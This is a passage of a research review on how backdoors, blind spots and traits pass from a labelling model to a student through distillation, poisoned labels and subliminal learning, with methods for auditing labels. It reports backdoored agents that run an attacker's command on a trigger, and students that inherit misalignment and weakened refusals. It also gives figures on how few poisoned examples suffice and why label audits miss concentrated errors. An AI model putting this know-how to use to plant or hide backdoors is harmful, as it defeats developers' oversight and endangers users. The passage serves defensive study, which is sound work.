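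Distillation on clean images works against an ordinary backdoor, and before this result many researchers regarded it as a defence against backdoors. In the same study, a conventional backdoor had a success rate of 99.8% in the labeller and 0.2% in its student. However, labels designed to pass on a backdoor did so even though the images were clean.

The attack did not always work so well. A trigger that altered only three pixels reached 21.2% with 1,000 wrong labels, and the trigger that had scored 99.4% reached 48.0% and 81.2% on two other network designs. Mislabelling random images from the attacked class, rather than chosen ones, took about ten times as many wrong labels and reduced accuracy far more. An honest labeller is therefore very unlikely to create such a backdoor by chance, and a developer who trusts the source of the labels can mostly ignore this case.

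In Jha and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knew the student's design and training images. The later paper *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) assumed an attacker who publishes a backdoored labeller without knowing who will use it or how. The students trained on clean images that the attacker had never seen, giving equal weight to the true labels and the labeller's probabilities. Across three student designs, the attack succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 81% on ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes. The students' accuracy was within one percentage point of that of students trained with a clean labeller.

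A backdoor's success rate in the labeller is a poor predictor of its success rate in the student. Wang and Zhao made several versions that succeeded at least 99% of the time in the labeller, but their success rates in the corresponding students ranged from 3.6% to 97.4%. The rate in the student also depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that developers often raise before training to flatten the labeller's probabilities, so that the student learns more from the classes the labeller rates as unlikely. Without flattening, the backdoor succeeded 21.1% of the time in the student. At a temperature of 3, it succeeded 96.0% of the time, and accuracy was only about a point higher.

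This suggests that the backdoor was passed on through small differences between the probabilities for ordinary images. Subliminal learning is similar, in that a student picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. A developer worried about a downloaded labeller could reduce the risk by training on unflattened probabilities. Hard labels should carry even less of this signal, but they don't prevent every attack, since the 1,000 wrong labels in Jha and colleagues' attack were hard labels.

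Some published evidence of transfer is weak because the trigger also fools models without a backdoor. Wang and Zhao rebuilt an earlier attack and tested its trigger on CIFAR-10 classifiers that had no backdoor. The trigger fooled a clean labeller on 94% of images and its clean students on 85% to 97%, so its effect was a general one on image classifiers and owed little to distillation. Wang and Zhao's own trigger fooled clean students on fewer than 5% of images. Anyone who finds that a student responds to a suspected trigger should also test the trigger on a comparable model that never learned from the suspect labeller.

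### The number of wrong labels and their share

Developers often set a quality target for labels, such as 99% correct, but that percentage is almost useless for judging blind spots. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a few dozen wrong examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier at every training-set size they tried, from about 8,000 examples to 33,000.

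This follows from the averaging over similar inputs described earlier. If every input that carries a trigger has the wrong label, correct labels on other inputs do not offset the wrong ones. The same applies to honest errors. Suppose the developer in the 100,000-message example adds 900,000 correctly labelled messages on other subjects. Wrong labels fall from 0.45% of the data to 0.045%, but 90% of the slice's harmful messages are still mislabelled, so the student still misses them. More data helps only if it includes correct labels on the slice itself.

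A student cannot learn a pattern from one or two examples among thousands, so there must be some minimum number, but it varies from case to case. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 25 examples to bias their labeller, while Jha and colleagues needed hundreds of wrong labels for a trigger that the training images did not contain.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, cite earlier work on language models in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough, regardless of the size of the training text. In their own experiments, cutting the poisoned share of the text from 0.1% to 0.0005%, which was still 2,500 documents, reduced the attack success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of poisoned documents fell along with the share. Either could explain the weaker result, so it does not contradict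 the earlier work.

### Correct labels from other sources

Many training sets mix machine labels with labels from people or from a second model. Enough correct labels on the slice will outweigh the labeller's errors, and the 50% rule can be used to work out how many are needed.

In the 100,000-message example, the labeller gets 90% of the slice's harmful messages wrong. Suppose somebody else correctly labels a random share s of those messages, and the developer uses these labels in place of the labeller's. The labeller's error rate on the rest is still 90%, so the wrong share of the labels on the slice's harmful messages becomes

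wrong share = 0.9 × (1 − s)

This is below one half when s exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. The slice has 500 harmful messages, so 223 correct labels are enough and 222 are not. For a labeller with any error rate e above one half, the condition is

s > 1 − 1/(2e)

At an error rate of 60%, correct labels on a sixth of the harmful messages would do. At 100%, it takes half.

The number also depends on how the developer uses the new labels. If the developer labels additional messages and leaves the old labels in place, correct labels will outnumber the 450 errors only after 401 new harmful messages on the subject are added. If a reviewer can find the wrong labels and correct only those, 201 corrections are enough.

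These figures assume that the developer knows which subject is affected, in which case reviewers could get enough correct labels by checking about 450 messages on it. Otherwise, they would have to check messages at random, and covering 44% of the slice would mean relabelling more than 44,000 of the 100,000 messages. With a budget of 5,000 random checks, they would relabel about 25 harmful messages in the slice, and the share of wrong labels among the slice's harmful messages would fall only from 90% to 85.5%.

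A second model can supply the other labels only if it does not have the same blind spot. Khan and Misri's data suggested that language models often confuse the same options, and antivirus vendors copied one another's verdicts, so two labellers may agree on a wrong label.

Distillation often trains the student on two labels for each input, the labeller's and the true one, with a weight on each. If the training data covered the slice, the same arithmetic would apply to these weights, and the blind spot would disappear once the true labels had more than 4/9 of the weight. In Wang and Zhao's experiments, no training image carried the trigger, so the correct labels all fell outside the slice.

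| Weight on the labeller | Weight on the true labels | Student's attack success rate | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 18.5% | 90.1% |

The backdoor was still strong when the true labels had 70% of the weight. Those labels were for ordinary images, which the labeller mostly classified correctly anyway, so the student never saw the right answer for an image with the trigger. Giving the true labels 90% of the weight weakened the backdoor, probably because the student was then learning little from the labeller. The student was also more accurate than with a 10% weight on the true labels. A developer who has true labels for every input therefore has little reason to rely heavily on a labeller of uncertain origin.

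### Students that correct their labeller

A student sometimes predicts better than the model that labelled its data. When the student is also the more capable model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong student might therefore avoid learning a labeller's blind spot.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise the usual explanation, which is that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. They make this exact for a simple kind of student that finds the closest match to the labels among the functions it can represent. If error means the average squared difference from the true values,

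labeller's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = A + inherited part

Here A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student has a lower error than its labeller when the filtered part is larger than A.

The labeller's accuracy therefore does not determine what the student learns. In one of Li and Cai's examples, labellers with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Errors like these would result if the labeller's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and A were 2. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its labeller's.

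If a blind spot covers a recognisable subject, any student that can recognise the subject will inherit the blind spot. Greater capacity can therefore make the problem worse, because a student too crude to recognise the subject would not copy the error. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with poisoned training text, where the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations.

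Developers cannot tell from unlabelled data whether the student has corrected the labeller. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, labeller outputs and trained students. Only the true values differ, yet the student's error is 3 lower than its labeller's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A disagreement between student and labeller is therefore not evidence that the student is right, and the developer needs reference labels to find out whether it is. In their model, the number of reference labels needed to choose between several labellers depends on the number of labellers and how they differ, not on the student's size.

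Stopping training early can help a student ignore wrong labels, because networks tend to learn widespread patterns before they memorise exceptions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a version of this for a simplified network with plenty of data, where a student stopped at a suitable time fits all the correctly labelled training examples. The paper also describes earlier experiments on language tasks, including predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where early stopping improved some students and training too long made them worse.

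Stopping training early probably does little to remove a blind spot. When errors are scattered, the wrong labels are the exceptions, and a student whose training stops early never memorises them. In the slice of the 100,000-message example, 90% of the harmful messages carry the wrong label, so the 50 correct labels are the exceptions, and the student would fail to learn those instead.

Pretraining offers better protection, though how much is uncertain. Jha and colleagues took 1,500 wrong labels designed for a small network trained from scratch and used them to train only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. The attack succeeded 40% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in the small network. The mismatch between the two designs could explain some of the difference, but the same labels still reached 98% in another network trained from scratch. The transformer was probably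 protected to some extent by its existing features and by having most of its weights fixed.

But a student's earlier training does not always protect it. De Muri and colleagues' students were all pretrained and safety-trained language models, and some still acquired backdoors. Lin and colleagues' speech recogniser had transcribed "survives" correctly before it learned the labeller's mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that students of weak labellers still perform worse than students trained on true labels, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the inputs in use differ from those in training. A blind spot often consists of confidently wrong labels, so a developer should not count on a strong student to correct it.

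### Clean training afterwards

Developers often train a model further on data they have checked. Hu and colleagues tested whether this removes earlier faults in language models. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using three stages of clean training: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The poisoned text planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

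In the largest model, the clean training had essentially no effect on the attack success rate, which was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. For a different trigger, a string that does not occur in ordinary text, the rates were much lower, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

These percentages count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but a classifier normally judges each message once. If every request had the same chance p of success on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

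1 − (1 − p)³²

This equals 92.7% when p is about 8%, so the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. It could also be much higher if some requests nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. The 92.7% shows that the backdoor survived, but it is not comparable with the success rates of the image classifiers described above.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. After the first phase of training, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

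Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. The dilution experiment had the same gap, because none of the correct labels were for examples in the slice. A pretrained model could therefore have a blind spot before any labelling begins, and fine-tuning it as a classifier on clean labels may not remove the blind spot. Hu and colleagues' experiment involved agents, so how often this happens in classifiers is unknown.

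Training aimed at removing backdoors can do better. Wang and Zhao applied one such method to their backdoored labellers before distillation, using a small set of clean images to correct the labellers' internal processing. For one labeller, this lowered the student's attack success rate from 97.5% to 3.3%, about the level of a student that never had the backdoor. The student's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%, and the labeller's fell by 17 points. Wang and Zhao think their backdoor both spread and was easy to remove because it consisted of slight shifts in the labeller's outputs on ordinary images.

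### What each condition predicts

The table applies to students that can recognise the slice, except where it mentions the student's capacity. No single row is enough to judge whether a blind spot will survive, but correct labels on the slice matter more than any other condition.

| Condition | The blind spot will probably survive if | It will probably disappear if | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
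| Training inputs | they include many examples from the slice, or come from a synthetic or untrusted source | they are real, trusted and almost never touch the slice | an attacker can design labels or a labeller to pass on a trigger that the data lacks |
| Origin of the wrong labels | they follow a regular pattern, or somebody chose them to plant a backdoor | they are scattered accidents | a regular error needs no attacker |
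| Number of wrong labels | they are the majority among similar inputs, even if there are only a few dozen | correct labels outnumber them among similar inputs | a handful may be too few for the student to learn from |
| Correct labels from elsewhere | they fall outside the slice, or come from a model with the same blind spot | they cover enough of the slice (in the example, more than 4/9 of its harmful messages) | the student may lose some accuracy on the slice even when errors are a minority |
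| The student | it has the capacity to tell the slice apart | it cannot tell the slice apart, or it has good prior knowledge and training changes few of its weights | pretrained students have still copied errors they did not make before |
| Later training | the clean data never touches the slice | it includes enough correct labels on the slice, or uses a method designed to remove backdoors | removal can cost accuracy |

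## Transfer through data with no wrong labels

Checking the labels can reveal errors, but it can't show that a student trained on them is safe. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait, such as a preference or a tendency to misbehave, from outputs with no detectable mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from language models that write text for a student to imitate, so the "labels" in these experiments are usually words or numbers.

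### Number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else, then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. This student's preference for owls rose substantially. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5. Their student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a labeller without the instruction.

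Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful answers, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. Computer code and written reasoning carried traits too. Neither searching the data by hand nor searching it with language models reliably revealed the trait. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering and paraphrasing a dataset did not reliably remove one kind of poison.

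The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a labeller with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all their weights, and 87% of the time when it could adjust only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. A developer who finds no transfer with one training method cannot assume the same for another. Using a larger number of distinct training examples also strengthened the effect.

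### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to the labellers in this report. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. They trained the labeller on handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the labeller and was trained only to match its three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real handwritten digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

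In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the labeller's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of auxiliary outputs from one, and levelled off between five and ten. The knowledge passed through the layers that the digit and auxiliary outputs share. When the researchers froze those layers, the student's accuracy stayed at chance.

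### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this result. Suppose the labeller and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the labeller's weights by a small amount Δ.

1. On any input, the labeller's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each weight.
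2. The student trains to close this gap. If the loss is half the squared gap, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size.
3. Multiplying the student's change by the labeller's, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative. The student therefore moves closer to the labeller whatever the input, unless the labeller's training did not change its output on that input, in which case the student does not move.

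For example, suppose the labeller's training raised one weight by 2 and another by 1. If an unrelated output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 3 for each unit of the second, the labeller's output changes by 2 − 3 = −1, leaving it 1 lower than the student's. To match it, the student changes its weights in the proportion −1 to 3. This moves the student away from the labeller on the first weight and towards it on the second. The sum (−1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 1 is positive, so the student ends up closer overall. Li and colleagues use the same algebra to show that such a step also tends to improve the student at the task the labeller trained on.

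If the two models start with different weights, the gap in the first step also includes the original difference between them, and their slopes differ too. The result is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78% of the time. The average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but its effect accumulated over many steps. When they removed the aligned part of each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, yet it matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A student's agreement with its labeller on the training data therefore does not show whether it has picked up the trait.

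### The dispute over shared starting weights

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for transfer, at least over one step. It doesn't show whether they are necessary. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass a preference to Qwen2.5. The preference did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

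In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026), Hadley and Gultepe argued that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. They added random noise to the weights of two language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both labeller and student. The shift in animal preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They concluded that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, which a model with a different start would not share. However, they never tested a labeller and student with different starting weights.

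Tang, Anand and Paulo ran that test in October for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in known ways. For each pairing of labeller and student, they tried many training settings and measured how much probability the student gave to the labeller's favourite animal. They then counted the students that scored higher than every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased labeller.

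| Labeller and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

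Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Preferences also passed between OLMo models that differed in both starting weights and training text. The median gain was 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 when the teacher and student were the same model. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but the effect is usually small without them. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so the typical gain across all students was smaller. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

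Much of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Cloud and colleagues asked students for their favourite animal and compared averages over a handful of runs, which would probably miss a gain of one or two points. Tang and colleagues read the probabilities directly and looked for unusually high scores among thousands of runs. Hadley and Gultepe's result is compatible with theirs if only part of the signal is specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting that the internal pattern behind a preference helps a model predict its own biased text more reliably than another model's. Feng and colleagues also found transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

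By contrast, when students trained on the labeller's full probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage if labeller and student were the same model, and the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include the one for the animal's name, so the data is still related to the trait. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, almost to zero when the smaller of two Pythia models labelled data for the larger.

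### Sampled text and full probabilities

Some traits also pass to students more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares two traits in Qwen and Gemma models. Some labellers had trained on questions from two science benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The students learned from number sequences or from answers to ordinary questions, and either imitated the labeller's sampled text or matched its probabilities for each next word. The table shows the average change across four students, in percentage points, with a trigger made of common words.

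| Training data | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, sampled text | +3.2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Numbers, probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| Answers, sampled text | +4.8 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Answers, probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | +56.8 |

Benchmark knowledge passed to the student through both sampled text and probabilities, while the backdoor passed almost only through probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training shifts a model's outputs broadly, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary sampled text almost unchanged. The probabilities can still reveal slight changes in the likelihood of words the labeller did not choose.

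Some of the benchmark gains don't depend on the labeller's benchmark training. One student's GPQA score rose by 2.0 points with numbers from a labeller that had no benchmark training, compared with 3.5 points for the benchmark-trained labeller, a difference of three questions on a test of 198. The evidence that benchmark training transfers is stronger on ARC-Challenge, where sampled numbers from the benchmark-trained labeller raised the same student's score by 6.3 points, while those from the other labeller lowered it by 2.6. Most results come from a single training run.

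The backdoor may also have failed to pass through sampled text because each student saw only 3,000 examples. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used far more. Its labeller answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained to match the labeller's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. When a student trained on 4.5 million sequences of sampled numbers alone, the rate for female names peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. A backdoor can therefore pass through sampled text, but much less easily than through matched probabilities.

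### Labellers with weakened refusals

A general loss of safety passes to a student more easily than a backdoor does. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 to varying degrees by altering the models' internal activity. Each weakened model answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a student, a copy of the original model, on those answers. They then sent 100 harmful requests to every weakened model and every student.

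| Suppression of refusals | Llama 2 labeller complied | Llama 2 student complied | Qwen2.5 labeller complied | Qwen2.5 student complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Llama 2 student stayed safe until its labeller had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen2.5 student became less safe at every step. At the strongest setting, the Llama 2 student took on 32% of its labeller's added compliance and the Qwen2.5 student took on 61%. The prompts were harmless, but the answers may have contained visible differences, such as fewer warnings, so some of the transfer could be ordinary imitation. The study also had no control that altered the labeller's activity in a random direction.

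### What this means for hard labels

A classifier that supplies only hard labels can pass on much less than a model that supplies generated text. A list of ten numbers below 1,000 can carry about 100 bits of information, while a choice between "harmful" and "harmless" carries at most one. (Some language-model researchers, including Tang and colleagues, also call sampled text a "hard label", but here the term means only a class label.) If a hidden trait changes none of the labels on the training inputs, the student receives the same data a clean classifier would have given it, so the trait cannot pass to the student.

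A trait can reach the student only through labels that differ from a clean labeller's, but those labels need not be wrong. On a borderline message, a shift in the labeller's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label, and a reviewer might accept either one. Many such changes could form a pattern without any clear errors. In Jha and colleagues' hard-label backdoor, by contrast, the labels were plainly wrong.

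The nearest evidence comes from models that judge another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student write number sequences and a judge, a copy of the same model with a favourite animal, pick a better and a worse one. They trained one student on these choices and another on the reverse. The first gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. But they worked out the choices from the judge's internal probabilities and picked two sequences out of five, so each selection can convey about four bits. When the judge instead compared two sequences and its answer decided the choice, as with an ordinary labeller, the results were weak and inconsistent, and the preference for cats moved the wrong way.

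In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the student one numerical score from a judge model for each output. They found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but the effect typically changed the relative odds of two animal names by only a few percent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

None of these experiments trained a student on an ordinary classifier's hard labels. Even the digit classifier's student learned to match numerical outputs, which carry more information than hard labels. A direct test would take a labeller with a known blind spot, remove the affected slice and every wrong label from its output, and train students on the remaining hard labels, starting some from the labeller's initial weights and others from different ones. Without that test, the evidence suggests that the risk is low when the student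 is built on a different base model and higher when a team fine-tunes labeller and student from the same checkpoint.

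## Finding the blind spot in the labels and in the student

Developers can look for a blind spot in the training labels and in the student's answers. They should check the labels first, because they can do so before paying for training. They then need to test the trained student on reference labels, since a small audit can miss incorrect labels and a student can also pick up a fault from data that contains no faults.

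### Reviewing a random sample of labels

In the simplest audit, a person relabels a random sample and compares the results with the labeller's. Suppose a data set has N labels, k of them wrong, and the reviewer checks n. Each wrong label has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

The first two rows of the table use the 100,000-message example. The other two assume 32 wrong labels in 33,000, roughly the scale at which Bowers and colleagues could still backdoor a safety classifier.

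| Labels | Wrong labels | Labels reviewed | Wrong labels found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 450 | 200 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 33,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 33,000 | 32 | 3,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

Finding a few errors does not reveal the pattern. In the 100,000-message example, a reviewer who checks 1,000 messages finds four or five of the 450 wrong labels. If the labeller also gets 1% of the other messages wrong at random, the reviewer finds about ten of those errors too. The reviewer will notice that four or five of the 14 or 15 mistakes share a subject only if they think to sort the mistakes that way.

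Much larger samples can miss patterns too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a full review of a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years and found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. The researchers had earlier sampled 16,000 training pages and estimated that 8.1% were mislabeled, not counting pages that fit two categories. The full review put that figure at 8.97%. Only after seeing many pages from both categories did the reviewers notice that press releases were labeled sometimes as "news article" and more often as "presentation".

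Once a developer suspects a particular subject, a handful of reviews is usually enough. In the 100,000-message example, the labeller marked 950 of the slice's 1,000 messages as harmless, and 450 of those labels are wrong. Five random checks among the 950 would miss all the errors only about 4% of the time:

(500/950)⁵ ≈ 0.04

A developer who doesn't suspect any particular subject can sort the messages by subject and check five labelled harmless from each. With 100 subjects, this takes 500 reviews. If the affected subject had only 100 messages, 45 of them wrongly marked harmless, this check would still find an error about 96% of the time. Reviewing 500 of all 100,000 messages at random would miss all 45 about 80% of the time. But checking by subject works only if the blind spot matches one of the chosen subjects. A blind spot tied to a dialect or a trigger phrase could be spread thinly across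 all of them.

### Comparing the labels with a second labeller

A second model can label the same messages cheaply, so people need to review only those where the two sets of labels differ. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) divides the work similarly for data on word meanings, with models flagging suspicious labels and experts making the final decision.

Labellers often disagree for reasons unrelated to a blind spot. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models on BeaverTails, a data set for judging whether chatbot answers are safe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same family.

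Suppose a second labeller catches 90% of the harmful messages that the first missed on the affected subject, and disagrees with the first on 10% of all other messages. They disagree on about 10,360 of the 100,000 messages, but only 405 of these (4%) are blind-spot errors. A reviewer who checks 100 disagreements would find about four such errors, compared with an average of 0.45 in 100 random messages. Comparing disagreement rates by subject shows the blind spot more clearly and requires no reviewer. The labellers disagree on 46% of the messages on the affected subject and on 10% elsewhere.

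A high rate of disagreement may also mean that a subject is hard to judge. To separate the two explanations, Xu and colleagues give the model's instructions to two people who did not help set the reference labels, and have them label a small sample. If people make a certain type of error at rate h and the model makes it at rate m, the part of the model's errors attributed to the task is

h/(h + m) × m

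For example, if people get 5% wrong and the model gets 20% wrong, the formula attributes 4 of the 20 points to ambiguity in the task and 16 to the model's own errors. The formula is only a rough guide, because it would still attribute half of the errors to the model if people and the model both got 20% wrong. Xu and colleagues designed it for ratings on a scale, but a developer could make the same comparison on a suspicious slice of the data.

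A second labeller can't expose errors that it shares with the first. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which language models had disagreed with human annotators, and found that many of the supposed model errors were the annotators' own. The study did not review records on which the two agreed, and speculated that shared errors there were very rare or nonexistent. Assuming the same of two language models would be risky, because they may have learned the same shortcut from similar text. A developer should choose a second labeller from a different model family and still review some labels on which the two labellers agree.

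In Khan and Misri's data, most of the student's errors were on items where the two labellers agreed. The student, Laya, differed from the test label on 39.9% of the 37 items where the labellers disagreed and on 12.2% of the rest, but those 37 items accounted for only 11% of its errors. For the other 89% of errors, both labellers gave the same answer and the student gave a different one, so comparing the labellers would not have led a reviewer to those items.

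### Looking for labels that surprise a model

Confident learning and area under the margin are automatic checks that need neither reference labels nor a second labeller. As *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains, both train a model on the suspect labels themselves and use its behaviour to pick out the likely errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out the steps. Confident learning works as follows:

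1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and use it to predict class probabilities, so that no model makes predictions for its own training examples.
2. For each class, take the examples labelled with it and average the probability that the models gave to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, assign the example to that class. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable class.
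4. Flag the example if the assigned class differs from its label. The number of flagged examples for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and in which direction.

A simpler version skips the thresholds and flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label.

Area under the margin needs only one training run. At each pass through the data, it records the model's score for an example's label minus its highest score for any other class. It averages this margin over the run and flags the examples with the lowest averages as suspicious. Like early stopping, the method relies on networks memorising exceptions late, so a wrongly labelled example usually has a negative margin for much of training.

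Both methods assume that, among similar examples, most have the right label. The table shows the results of applying the simpler version of confident learning to the 450 wrong labels, using the idealised student from earlier.

| | Errors scattered | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that a mislabelled message is harmful | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 450 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
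| Correct labels flagged | 0 | 50 |

When the errors are concentrated, the method flags the only 50 harmful messages in the slice that have the correct label. A developer who accepted its suggestions would have 500 wrong labels instead of 450. The full version avoids this mistake but still finds none of the errors, because the model gives every harmful message in the slice a 0.90 probability of being harmless and 0.10 of being harmful. Both are below the class thresholds, which exceed 0.99.

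Area under the margin fails for the same reason. The model learns early to label messages of this kind "harmless", so the 450 wrong labels soon have positive margins and the 50 correct ones look suspicious.

### How well the detectors work

Pickler and colleagues compared methods for detecting wrong labels on image and tabular data, mostly with artificial errors. They had each method flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. They created scattered errors by spreading the wrong labels over all the other classes, and concentrated errors by moving a fifth of each class's labels to one other class. The confident learning figures are for the simpler version of that method, with predictions from models that had not trained on the example being checked.

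| Data | Labels that were wrong | Missed by area under the margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scattered errors | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, concentrated errors | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, scattered errors | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, concentrated errors | 20% | 22% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators' errors | 9% | 24% | 30% |
| Food photographs, real errors | 19% | 38% | 44% |

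Concentrating the errors hurt confident learning badly, even though 80% of the labels in each class were still correct. It affected area under the margin much less on CIFAR-10, but that method missed far more on CIFAR-100 and on real errors. The best all-round method in the benchmark was a variant that averages the model's probabilities over all passes before computing the margin. It missed 6% of the concentrated errors on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100. The blind spot in the 100,000 messages makes the wrong label more common than the right one among similar messages, and none of the artificial tests did this with images.

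A developer who receives a finished student may have no record of its training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that had memorised at least 99% of their wrong labels. Comparing the classifiers' predictions or internal features with the labels found at most 7% of the errors. Self-influence, a score used in data attribution, also became much less useful.

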